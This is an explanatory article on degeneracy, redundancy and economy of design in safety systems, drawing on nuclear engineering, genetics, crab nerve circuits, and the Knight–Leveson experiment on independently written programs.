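# Degeneracy and redundancy in safety architectures for complex systems

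## What degeneracy, redundancy and economy of design mean

A system is degenerate, in the biological sense, when structurally different parts can perform the same function in some conditions but behave differently in others. Degeneracy matters for safety because a fault in one kind of part won't necessarily disable another kind. Engineers can also make a system reliable by keeping spare copies of a part (redundancy) or by using as few parts as possible (economy of design).

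Engineers designing a plant that must keep cooling water moving over hot equipment could install two identical electric pumps, so that one takes over when the other wears out. They could instead install one electric pump and one diesel pump, or a single very simple pump with one moving part. The identical pumps are cheap to maintain because they share spares and a manual, but a power cut stops both, and a flaw in their common design may too. The diesel pump keeps running through a power cut, but it needs a fuel supply, a second maintenance routine and a valve to switch the flow between pumps. The single pump has no backup if it stops, but it has the fewest ways to fail, and an inspector can check all of it in an afternoon. Which design is safest depends on how often the pumps fail, how often they fail together, and what new faults the extra equipment introduces.

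### The terms

Redundancy means having more parts than the function needs. In its nuclear safety and security glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the word for both identical and different spares. The two electric pumps are an example of identical redundancy, because the spare is a copy. Each pump is also a channel, a complete path that can perform the safety function by itself.

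Engineers use "diversity" to mean deliberately making redundant parts different from each other. The IAEA's examples include using different working principles, manufacturers, design teams and measurements, such as having one automatic shutdown that responds to pressure and another that responds to temperature. The purpose is to avoid common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause, such as a design error, bad maintenance, an operator's mistake or a natural event. The parts may fail in different ways. A flood, for example, could short-circuit the electric pump's motor and block the diesel pump's air intake. Diversity protects well against a flaw in one design, but much less well against such a flood unless one of the pumps stands on higher ground.

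Degeneracy is close to diversity, but diversity is something a designer does, whereas degeneracy is a relation between parts that can exist without anyone planning it. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally found it throughout living things. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) distinguishes degeneracy from partial redundancy, in which parts share a single function but are available for it in different conditions. Degenerate parts also have functions of their own, and the conditions determine which function each part performs. Suppose the diesel pump normally feeds the fire hoses. It can replace the electric pump on most days, but not during a fire, when the hoses need it. Whether the pumps are interchangeable therefore depends on their circumstances as well as the pumps themselves, and a successful test in one set of circumstances does not show that they are interchangeable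 in another.

Additional functions can help in ways that plain spares can't. If one worker can do jobs X and Y, and another can do Y and Z, a surplus of people at X can relieve a shortage at Z even though nobody can do both. Whitacre and Bender simulated such chains with model proteins, each able to bind two targets. Systems of degenerate proteins withstood more combinations of disabled genes than systems of purely redundant ones. The advantage disappeared when only proteins directly related to the lost function could respond. This result concerns parts that are free to change jobs, which most safety equipment is not, since engineers tend to reserve it for one duty. The fire hose example shows why they might want to.

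"Degeneracy" also has two meanings separate from the one used here. Mathematicians call an object degenerate when it reduces to a simpler one, and researchers on artificial neural networks use the word for different parameter settings that produce the same behaviour.

Economy of design means using the fewest and simplest parts that do the job. In computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this principle "economy of mechanism".

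A safeguard is any part meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Defence in depth means stacking several safeguards, called layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, the term "has eluded precise definition", although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a definition since about 1998. Definitions differ on whether the layers must be independent. The IAEA calls the independent effectiveness of the levels "a necessary element". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of the US commission's definition that also calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers". A passage from the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes layers "so that if one safeguard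 fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm", without requiring them to be independent.

### How dependence changes the arithmetic

Failures are independent when knowing that one part has failed does not change the chance that another has. For two safeguards A and B, the general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose safeguards A and B each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, B still fails one time in ten when A has failed, so both fail one time in 100. If B always fails when A does, both fail one time in ten, and B adds no protection. If B never fails when A does, they never both fail. Testing each safeguard on its own would show one failure in ten in all three cases.

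In real pairs of parts, failures usually fall between independent and perfectly correlated. If each part fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 raises the probability that both fail from 1% to 2.8%.

Such a correlation can arise without any physical link between the parts. For example, two cameras might watch a fence. Each misses an intruder 5% of the time in clear air and 55% of the time in fog, and there is fog 10% of the time, so each camera misses 10% of intruders on average. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both cameras miss 3.25% of intruders, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the two averages. A failure mode is a condition in which a part may fail to do its job, and fog is a failure mode that both cameras share.

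Suppose a microphone replaces one of the cameras. It works normally in fog but misses 55% of intruders in high wind, which also occurs 10% of the time but never together with fog. Each device still misses 10% of intruders on average, but both miss only 0.75%, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. This improvement depends entirely on the devices having different weaknesses, so a microphone that also failed in fog would be no better than the second camera.

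Adding layers also cannot reduce the risk from a cause that makes all of them fail. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, calculates the probability that an attack gets through by multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities. If each layer missed one attack in ten, the result would be one in ten million. But if one attack in a hundred is of a kind that defeats all seven layers, the true figure is at least one in a hundred, and an eighth layer that misses the same attacks would not lower that minimum. *CivicShield* bases its argument on the layers being "independently-designed" and coming from different fields. Independent design may well make failures less correlated, but it does not guarantee that they are independent, and only a count of joint failures can establish how independent they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic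 AI* (2026) states explicitly that multiplication is valid if the layers fail independently and that the result otherwise needs correcting.

Designers can also miscount their layers. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes practitioners who train a language model to be more robust and treat this as defence in depth, when they have improved only one layer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, sets a stricter standard, under which safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted sensor or faulty learned component does not defeat them all.

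### Rules for combining safeguards

A system with more than one safeguard needs a rule for what happens when they disagree. A safeguard can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, which means acting when there is no hazard. The table gives the results for safeguards that fail independently, each missing 10% of hazards and raising a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases.

| The system acts when | Hazards missed | False alarms |
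|---|---|---|
| a single part signals | 10% | 1% |
| either of two signals | 1% | about 2% |
| both of two signal | 19% | 0.01% |
| two of three signal | 2.8% | about 0.03% |

The either-of-two rule misses a hazard only if both parts miss it (0.1²). The both-of-two rule misses a hazard if either part does (1 − 0.9²), so it catches fewer hazards than one part alone. The two-of-three rule misses a hazard if two or all three parts do (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

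Because hazards are rare, even the small false-alarm rates in the table can produce many false alarms. In a million events that include 100 real hazards, the either-of-two rule would miss about 1 hazard and raise almost 20,000 false alarms. Two-of-three would miss about 3 and raise about 300. An either-of-two rule therefore suits cases where acting does little harm, such as stopping a lift, and a both-of-two rule suits cases where the action is itself dangerous, such as firing an ejection seat. Two-of-three is a compromise that requires a third part and a device to count the votes. If the parts are so dependent that they always err together, every rule in the table gives 10% misses and 1% false alarms, the same as one part.

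### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered defence, likening each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese and its weaknesses to the holes. A hole in one slice does not normally cause an accident. Accidents happen when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, come from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years.

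*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to several people. James Reason had a medical metaphor of "resident pathogens" in organisations. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, contributed the idea of defence in depth, and he and Reason drew the first version of the model on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, suggested the image of Swiss cheese.

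The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that Reason's picture assumes independent barriers. This is a fair criticism of the drawing, which shows no connection between the slices. Reason's text allows for dependence, because one management decision, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, could open holes in several layers at once. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement model, repeats the complaint that the picture is static. The drawing is static, but Reason wrote that the holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location".

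The Swiss cheese model has a more serious limit when the threat is a deliberate attack. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the model, notes that it draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". That suits medical mishaps, but an attacker looks for the holes and can keep trying until they line up. If the layers together stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

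What the attacker learns from each failed attempt also matters. Two locks with 100 settings each have 10,000 combinations between them, but if each lock clicks when its own setting is right, a burglar needs at most 200 tries. The IAEA's separate definition of defence in depth for nuclear security allows for such attackers, since it covers layers that they might circumvent as well as overcome.

The Swiss cheese picture is nevertheless widely used for threats that include attackers. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates layered safeguards for AI models with a Swiss cheese diagram. It also found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure, so a safeguard that stops most single attempts may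 still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

### The case for fewer parts

Every part that engineers add for safety can fail. If the electric and diesel pumps each fail one time in ten, independently, the plant loses both 1% of the time. Suppose the valve between them jams one time in a hundred and blocks all flow when it does. The plant now loses its cooling almost 2% of the time, and the valve accounts for about half of the losses. A device that counts votes can also disable the whole system if it fails, because every channel's signal passes through it.

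Parts also interact, and a reviewer who wants to rule out harmful interactions has to consider every pair and then larger groups. Five parts form 10 pairs, and ten parts form 45. Errors are easier to overlook in a design that no single person can fully understand. Spares can also hide faults. If one electric pump stops and its twin takes over, the plant appears healthy but has no backup left. According to the IAEA's glossary, a failed backup may go undetected until it is tested or until the system it backs up also fails.

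Still, economy has drawbacks as well as benefits, and Reason recognised both early. Larouzee and Le Coze list two relevant hypotheses among those he published in 1988. One was that a more complex system can contain more hidden faults, and the other was that a simpler system with poorer defences is more vulnerable to such faults than a complex, better-defended one. These were hypotheses rather than measurements, but both can be true, as in the pump example. With the valve included, the mixed pair loses cooling 2% of the time, so a single simple pump is safer only if it fails less often than that, which is less than a fifth as often as either of the other pumps. If the pumps' failures were as correlated as those of the two cameras in fog, the pair would lose cooling about 4.2% of the time, and the simple pump would only have to fail less often than that.

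Whitacre and Bender generally argue for degeneracy, but accept that plain redundancy is efficient and easier to understand when the environment is predictable and can vary in only a few ways. They expect degenerate parts to be worth their extra complexity when disturbances are hard to foresee.

An accident in January 1961 offers some support to each side. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them, and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. Ee and colleagues conclude that even a handful of defensive layers is too few for technology of this kind. But the loss of three layers in the same accident was a common-cause failure, and the mechanism that held was a simple low-voltage switch.

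## Genes and nerve circuits in living organisms

The idea that degeneracy makes a system safer comes largely from biology. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally found degeneracy at every level from genes to whole populations. They argued in 2001 that natural selection both depends on it and inevitably produces it. Selection requires organisms that differ, and degeneracy lets them differ in structure while they all still function. When conditions change, some of those differences begin to affect which organisms survive and breed. Selection produces degeneracy because it acts on survival and breeding regardless of the mechanism behind them, so several mechanisms with the same result can persist.

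Whitacre (2010) gives two examples from cells in *Degeneracy*. The adhesins, a family of yeast proteins, normally play different roles in development but can do each other's jobs when the cell makes them in different amounts. Glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, two chemical pathways for processing glucose, can also substitute for each other, although their total effects differ. Both pathways start from glucose, though, so a cell that runs out of it can use neither.

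### Codons and immune receptors

The genetic code is the classic example of degeneracy. A codon is a three-letter group in a gene's message that specifies one amino acid, a building block of proteins. There are 61 codons for 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several synonymous codons. For example, GCU and GCC both specify alanine, so a mutation that changes one into the other does not change the protein's sequence.

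It is debatable whether synonymous codons are different enough to count as degenerate. GCU and GCC differ by a single letter, and the same molecular machine, the ribosome, reads both, so anything that stops the ribosome disables every codon at once. Synonymous codons are nearly identical copies in a well-fed cell, but they can behave differently under stress. Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel reported in 2013 that when bacteria ran short of an amino acid, genes using some of its codons kept producing much more protein than genes using others. Synonymous codons therefore fit the definition, but only just. They also aren't backups in the way a second pump is, because each position in a gene holds one codon with no other in reserve, though they do allow the code to tolerate some spelling mistakes.

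The immune system is a better example. Immune cells carry receptors that bind to foreign molecules. Whitacre and Bender note that each receptor can bind many different molecules, and that many receptors can recognise the same molecule. If a virus escapes one receptor, another may therefore still bind to it.

But immune receptors also have a common cause of failure. The body removes or silences immune cells that react strongly to its own molecules, and because each receptor binds many targets, doing so also removes protection against foreign molecules that resemble the body's own. Calis, de Boer and Keşmir estimated in 2012 that about a third of the foreign protein fragments presented to T cells, one of the main types of immune cell, were indistinguishable to them from the body's own. Having many different receptors doesn't help against those fragments if the same process has removed all the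 receptors that fit them.

### Measuring how far parts overlap

Edelman had already proposed numerical measures of redundancy and degeneracy with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns in 1999. The measures use mutual information, which is the amount that the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the definitions:

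H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

P(a) is the probability that A is in state a, and the sum runs over all of A's possible states. H(A) is the entropy of A, or the uncertainty about its state, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(A,B) is the uncertainty about A and B taken together, and MI(A;B) is the mutual information between them.

Mutual information doesn't reveal which thing affects the other, so the experimenter disturbs some of the system's parts at random and records how the output responds. The two measures are then:

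R(X;O) = Σⱼ MIᴾ(Xⱼ¹;O) − MIᴾ(X;O)

D(X;O) = Σₖ [⟨MIᴾ(Xⱼᵏ;O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X;O)]

R is redundancy and D is degeneracy. X is the whole system of n parts, and O is its output. Xⱼᵏ is the jth subset of k parts, so Xⱼ¹ is a single part. The superscript P means that the experimenter has disturbed those parts, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of size k. Both sums run from 1 to n. R adds up the parts' individual effects and subtracts their combined effect. D compares the average effect of k parts with the share, k/n, that they would have if every part contributed equally and separately.

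A staircase lamp with a switch at the top and another at the bottom is a simple example with two parts. Flipping either switch changes the lamp. If an experimenter flips the top switch at random and leaves the bottom one alone, the top switch alone determines whether the lamp is on, which gives 1 bit. The bottom switch also gives 1 bit. Flipping both at random still gives only 1 bit, because the lamp can only be on or off. R is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For D, the single switches contribute 1 − ½ × 1 = ½ and the pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so D is ½. If each switch had its own lamp instead, the pair would give 2 bits, and R and D would both be zero.

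D can add information beyond R only when there are at least three parts, because with two parts D is always half of R. Suppose switch A controls one lamp, switch B controls a second, and switch C flips both. Any two switches can produce every on-off combination of the lamps, so any one can jam without harm.

| Arrangement | Information from all switches | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| two switches, each with its own lamp | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
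| two switches sharing one lamp | 1 bit | 1 | ½ |
| three switches sharing one lamp | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| switches A, B and C with two lamps | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The last two arrangements have the same D, but the one in which three switches share one lamp has twice the R. It can tolerate two jammed switches. The arrangement of A, B and C can tolerate only one, but it controls twice as many lamps. A high D relative to R is a sign that parts overlap without duplicating each other.

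Neither formula has a term for structure. Three switches of the same make have a D of 1, and replacing one of them with a remote control would not change the score. The score would also be the same if all three relied on one cable, although cutting that cable would disable them all. D therefore measures overlap in function, and an engineer would need another way to identify the structural differences that protect against common-cause failure.

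The results also depend on what the rest of the system is doing during the test. If someone keeps flipping the bottom switch at random, the lamp no longer gives any information about the top switch alone. Each switch then gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1, so R is −1 and D is −½, even though the wiring is the same. Kocaoglu and Alexander found negative values in some of their individual simulations. They suggest a similar reason, that Tononi and his colleagues developed the measure for networks with no activity of their own before the disturbance.

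Their simulations used networks of ten on/off genes that followed random logical rules. Cutting connections unexpectedly raised D, probably because isolated genes stopped changing and the formula treated a stuck gene like one with a stable output. When the researchers made every gene flip at random 5% of the time, cutting connections lowered D, as expected.

Large systems are a further problem because the number of subsets grows so quickly. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, point out that a network of 100 parts has more than 10³⁰ possible divisions into two groups. They also object that R is a single number that doesn't identify which parts are redundant. Their alternative uses only the wiring diagram. It finds the connections that can be removed without changing any part's positive or negative influences on the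 others, and counts them as a share of the total. In the chemical network of the worm *C. elegans*, most of the redundancy they found came from "currency metabolites", small molecules that take part in many reactions. Many of the worm's apparently separate routes probably depend on the same few molecules.

Ay and Krakauer proposed a measure closer to what a safety engineer would want to know. They remove a part and compare the remaining network with the original, accounting for how much the part contributed before its removal.

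### Deleting genes from yeast

Biologists have tested which genes baker's yeast needs by making strains that each lack one of its roughly 6,000 genes. Only about 1,000 genes proved essential, and yeast can live without any one of the others. In rich medium, which supplies nutrients that the cell would otherwise have to make, about 80% of deletions have no obvious effect.

Most of the deletions matter under some conditions, so yeast may have fewer true backups than these figures suggest. In 2008, Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported 1,144 assays of the deletion strains under various chemical and environmental stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. With that many tests, some of the effects could be due to chance, so the exact percentage depends on how strict the threshold is. But it is far above the 20% or so that show an obvious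 effect in rich medium.

Deleting a gene can be harmless either because another part performs its function or because the cell did not need the gene at the time. For example, a cell does not need a gene for making an amino acid when the medium already contains that amino acid. The 97% figure is consistent with both explanations, because degenerate parts are interchangeable only in some conditions.

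Deleting two genes at once helps separate the explanations. If one deletion reduces growth to 90% of normal and another reduces it to 80%, a strain with both should grow at 72% of normal, provided the effects are independent. The same multiplication rule applies to independent safeguards. If the strain dies, each gene probably compensates for the loss of the other. Geneticists have made more than 23 million yeast strains with two mutations each, and found about 550,000 combinations that reduced growth more than this rule predicts. These combinations tend to involve genes with related functions. Most pairs of genes therefore do not appear to compensate for each other, at least under the conditions tested.

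Many genes acting together may also compensate for a mutated gene, and tests of gene pairs would often miss this. Whitacre and Bender cite an estimate that more than half of genes' robustness to mutation comes from such distributed responses, and the rest from spare copies of genes.

A reliable result from deleting a gene in one strain may not hold in another. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, published in 2019, compared 3,786 gene deletions in four yeast strains under 38 conditions. The same deletion often had different effects in different strains, although the other three strains differed from the standard laboratory strain by an average of only five or six DNA letters per thousand. A part that is safe to remove from one system may therefore be necessary in a nearly identical one.

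### Similar rhythms from different crab circuits

In crabs and lobsters, a nerve circuit called the pyloric circuit drives rhythmic movements of part of the stomach. Its cells fire in a regular order, and biologists have studied it for decades because it has few cells and keeps working in a dish. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used computer models to find out how precisely the circuit's properties have to be set. They simplified the circuit to three model cells and simulated more than 20 million versions, varying the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of their connections.

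Only about 2% of the versions had a rhythm within the range that biologists had measured in real animals, but that was still several hundred thousand circuits. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different settings, so the circuit does not need one exact combination of settings.

A simulation can show that a circuit would work without showing that any animal has it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits could adequately settle how animals build theirs. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) reports that recordings have since confirmed that real animals have the same rhythm despite differences in the underlying circuits, which helps to answer this objection.

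Newer models have produced similar variety, with more freedom to vary in some parts of the circuit than in others. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simplified circuits that all had the same firing order and similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that the rhythm tolerated changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells' own electrical properties.

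Differences that have no visible effect in normal conditions can matter a great deal under stress. Bernard describes work by Haddad and Marder in which the rhythm stayed stable as the temperature rose in some animals but not in others. Heat speeds up each chemical reaction by a different amount, so its effect depends on the animal's mix of components. Marder's laboratory also tested crab circuits in fluid ranging from acidic (pH 5.5) to alkaline (pH 10.4). The rhythms generally survived between pH 6.1 and pH 8.8, but individual animals varied widely in their sensitivity.

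These failures would have been hard to predict from the normal rhythm alone. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different circuits will look the same when judged by their output. Disturbing the circuits can reveal their differences.

Averages can also hide these differences. Bernard considers a drug that blocks one type of potassium channel, which might weaken the rhythm in one animal and do nothing in another. If it weakened the rhythm by 40% in half the animals and had no effect in the rest, the average reduction would be 20%, which didn't occur in any animal. A safety engineer who tested a varied set of machines and reported only the average would make the same mistake.

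The crab results mostly concern degeneracy between individuals. They show that different animals can produce the same rhythm with different circuits, but they do not show that any one animal has a backup circuit. Degeneracy between individuals is closer to what neural-network researchers mean by the word. Bernard suggests that an individual could also benefit, because a circuit that loses one type of channel might readjust to another combination that works. That would take time, and the circuit would have to be able to reach such a combination.

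### Robustness and the capacity to evolve

Whitacre and Bender simulated systems of degenerate proteins and systems of redundant ones. Both kinds of system had the same total capabilities, and differed only in how each protein combined them. Any two redundant proteins shared both of their targets or neither, while degenerate proteins shared at most one. The degenerate systems' advantage grew with system size. About half of their robustness came from proteins that had no function in common with the disabled gene.

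Losing one gene sometimes changed the activity of many other proteins. Whitacre and Bender note that these changes would be hard to detect in practice, because most were small and the system's outward traits stayed the same. That may not matter in a living cell, but an inspector would struggle to work out which parts of such a system were compensating for a fault, or how much spare capacity remained.

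The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks of complexity. The proteins' contributions add together, and genes can combine functions with little or no restriction. The model has no equivalent of the jammed valve that could disable both pumps, so its results are optimistic for machines whose parts interfere with each other.

In his own paper, Whitacre connects degeneracy to the capacity to evolve. Many different sets of genes can produce the same traits, which partly explains how organisms can be robust to mutations yet still acquire new traits. If single mutations link these sets, they form a "neutral network", and a population can drift through it without harm. The new traits that the next mutation can produce differ from place to place in the network.

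In Whitacre's simulations, systems of redundant proteins withstood mutations well but could reach few new traits, even with a large neutral network. Replacing the redundant proteins with degenerate ones made the systems more robust and gave them access to many more traits. This is because copies that behave alike in familiar conditions also behave alike in new ones, while degenerate parts have other functions that may become useful.

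Whitacre observes that planners usually give each component one function and remove overlaps, so that cause and effect are easy to follow. He thinks this limits how well planned systems adapt. For a safeguard with one well-understood job, however, predictability may matter more than adaptability, because a reactor shutdown system that developed a new behaviour would probably be dangerous.

### From evolution to engineering

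Evolution has produced a lot of degeneracy, but this does not show that degeneracy is good design, because evolution can also produce complicated arrangements that give no benefit. Whitacre and Bender think organisms probably acquired much of their degeneracy passively, and they do not claim that it arose because it was useful.

Constructive neutral evolution, a theory that Arlin Stoltzfus proposed explicitly in 1999, describes one way this can happen. Suppose protein A does a job by itself and also happens to bind to protein B, with no effect on the job. A mutation then damages A, but A still works because B supports it. Because B makes the mutation harmless, selection doesn't remove it and it can spread by chance, after which A can no longer work alone. Further mutations tend to deepen the dependence, because there are more ways to damage a protein than to repair it.

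A proton pump in fungi seems to have become more complicated in a similar way. Biologists reconstructed its ancient proteins and found that a ring in the pump once contained two kinds of protein and now contains three. An ancestral gene had duplicated, and the two copies had then lost different abilities to bind to neighbouring proteins. Together the copies could still do everything the original had done, but the pump now needed both.

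In this case a spare became an additional point of failure. If each part independently fails one time in ten, a job that needs two parts fails almost twice as often as one that needs only one. Something similar could happen in a plant where a backup pump makes up for a worn main pump without anyone noticing. If nobody repairs the main pump, the plant will eventually need both pumps for work that one used to do.

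Some evolutionary biologists, including Eugene Koonin, argue that neutral evolution should be the default explanation for a complex feature until there is evidence that the feature brought an advantage. The same caution applies to engineers who take organisms as a model, because the number of overlapping parts in a cell is weak evidence that the overlap protects it. Removing parts and measuring what happens, as the yeast researchers did, provides much better evidence. Overlap that arose by accident can still protect an organism, however.

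A species can also survive losses that engineers cannot accept. Suppose 1,000 crabs face a shock that is equally likely to be any of ten kinds, and each type of circuit fails under exactly one kind. If all the crabs have the same type of circuit, the shock kills all of them one time in ten and none otherwise. If the crabs are split evenly among ten types with different weaknesses, every shock kills 100. In both cases, the average number of deaths is 100 and each crab has a one in ten chance of dying, but the variety saves the species from extinction.

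A country with several reactor designs is likewise less likely to lose all its nuclear power to a single design flaw. But people who live next to a reactor are protected only by the safeguards inside it, so the only differences that matter for them are those between its safeguards.

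## Independently written programs: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repeat

Spare copies of a program don't protect against mistakes in it, because every copy fails on the same inputs. N-version programming is meant to solve this problem through diversity. N teams each write their own version of the program from the same specification, without consulting each other. All the versions then run on each input, and a program called the voter compares their answers and outputs the majority answer.

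Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. Its appeal is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If three versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million. Some supporters concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Supporters also hoped to save on testing by running two versions on many inputs and examining only the disagreements. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

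All of this depends on separate teams rarely making mistakes that affect the same inputs.

### The 1986 experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of this assumption, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight taught at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, at the University of California, Irvine. They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, each write a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mainly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It must produce 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Knight and Leveson counted a single wrong result, or a crash, as a failure.

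The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and they sent their questions by email so that nobody could pick up hints in conversation. Each received 15 worked examples. A program entered the experiment only if it handled 200 random cases correctly. Knight and Leveson used a different set of cases for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

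They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of use.

The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. Knight and Leveson measured the difference with a standard statistic:

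z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

K is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a joint failure if the programs fail independently. z is the gap between the observed and expected numbers of joint failures, measured in standard deviations. The result was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

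The joint failures also involved more programs than chance would explain. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of the inputs, three or more failed on the other 704, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs.

### The faults behind the joint failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Some of the others were simple slips. For example, one programmer used the wrong coordinate in a calculation, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

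Four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but these programs compared numbers to limited precision. Cosines change very slowly near 0°, so the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by less than two parts in a million, and a limited-precision comparison may treat them as equal. This fault caused each of the four programs to fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it caused two or more to fail together on only eight inputs. A shared misunderstanding therefore does not necessarily lead to many joint failures.

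Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such points by measuring the angle they form at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs but another on only 37, because the rest of their calculations differed. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs, so neither could have corrected the other on them.

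Programs could also fail together because of different faults. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reported joint failures from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because the same inputs exposed these faults.

The students' shared background does not seem to explain the results, since the joint failures were not confined to either university. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none wrote programs with faults that caused failures on the same inputs. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

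### The critics and later experiments

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the test was unfair. They argued that N-version programming was a rigorous development method, that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process instead, and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the 200 cases only decided which programs entered the experiment. The programs were also more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average version failed on 27% of cases, though Knight and Leveson accepted that those cases might have been unusually hard.

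The critics also cited their own results from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), including one experiment in which six teams had removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this result counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and nobody had tested whether those programs failed independently.

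Another objection was that the specification in the 1986 experiment was only six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA, and so left little room for programs to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would make the programs more alike. Their reply is convincing on the statistics but less so on program size, because the programs in both experiments were small and neither experiment shows how often large systems would fail together.

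An experiment sponsored by the US space agency, NASA, later produced 20 programs at four universities. Its researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected independence.

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) provides the most favourable evidence for N-version programming. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation software as in the NASA experiment, from a corrected specification. Their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests. In a further 100,000 tests, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. There were only 57 joint failures, and all of them involved a poorly written version with hard-coded answers to particular test cases.

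A total number of joint failures close to what independence predicts can hide dependence in both directions. The individual failure counts imply about 63 joint failures under independence, which is close to the observed total. But two of the versions failed together on 25 inputs, when independence would predict about eight, and another two never failed together, when it would predict about 17.

Cai and colleagues also calculated that groups of three versions failed about 15,000 times less often than single versions. This figure seems too high for majority voting because they counted each joint failure once among the 5,984 possible groups of three, although any two versions belong to 32 of those groups. Counting all 32 gives an improvement of about 460 times, which is still very large.

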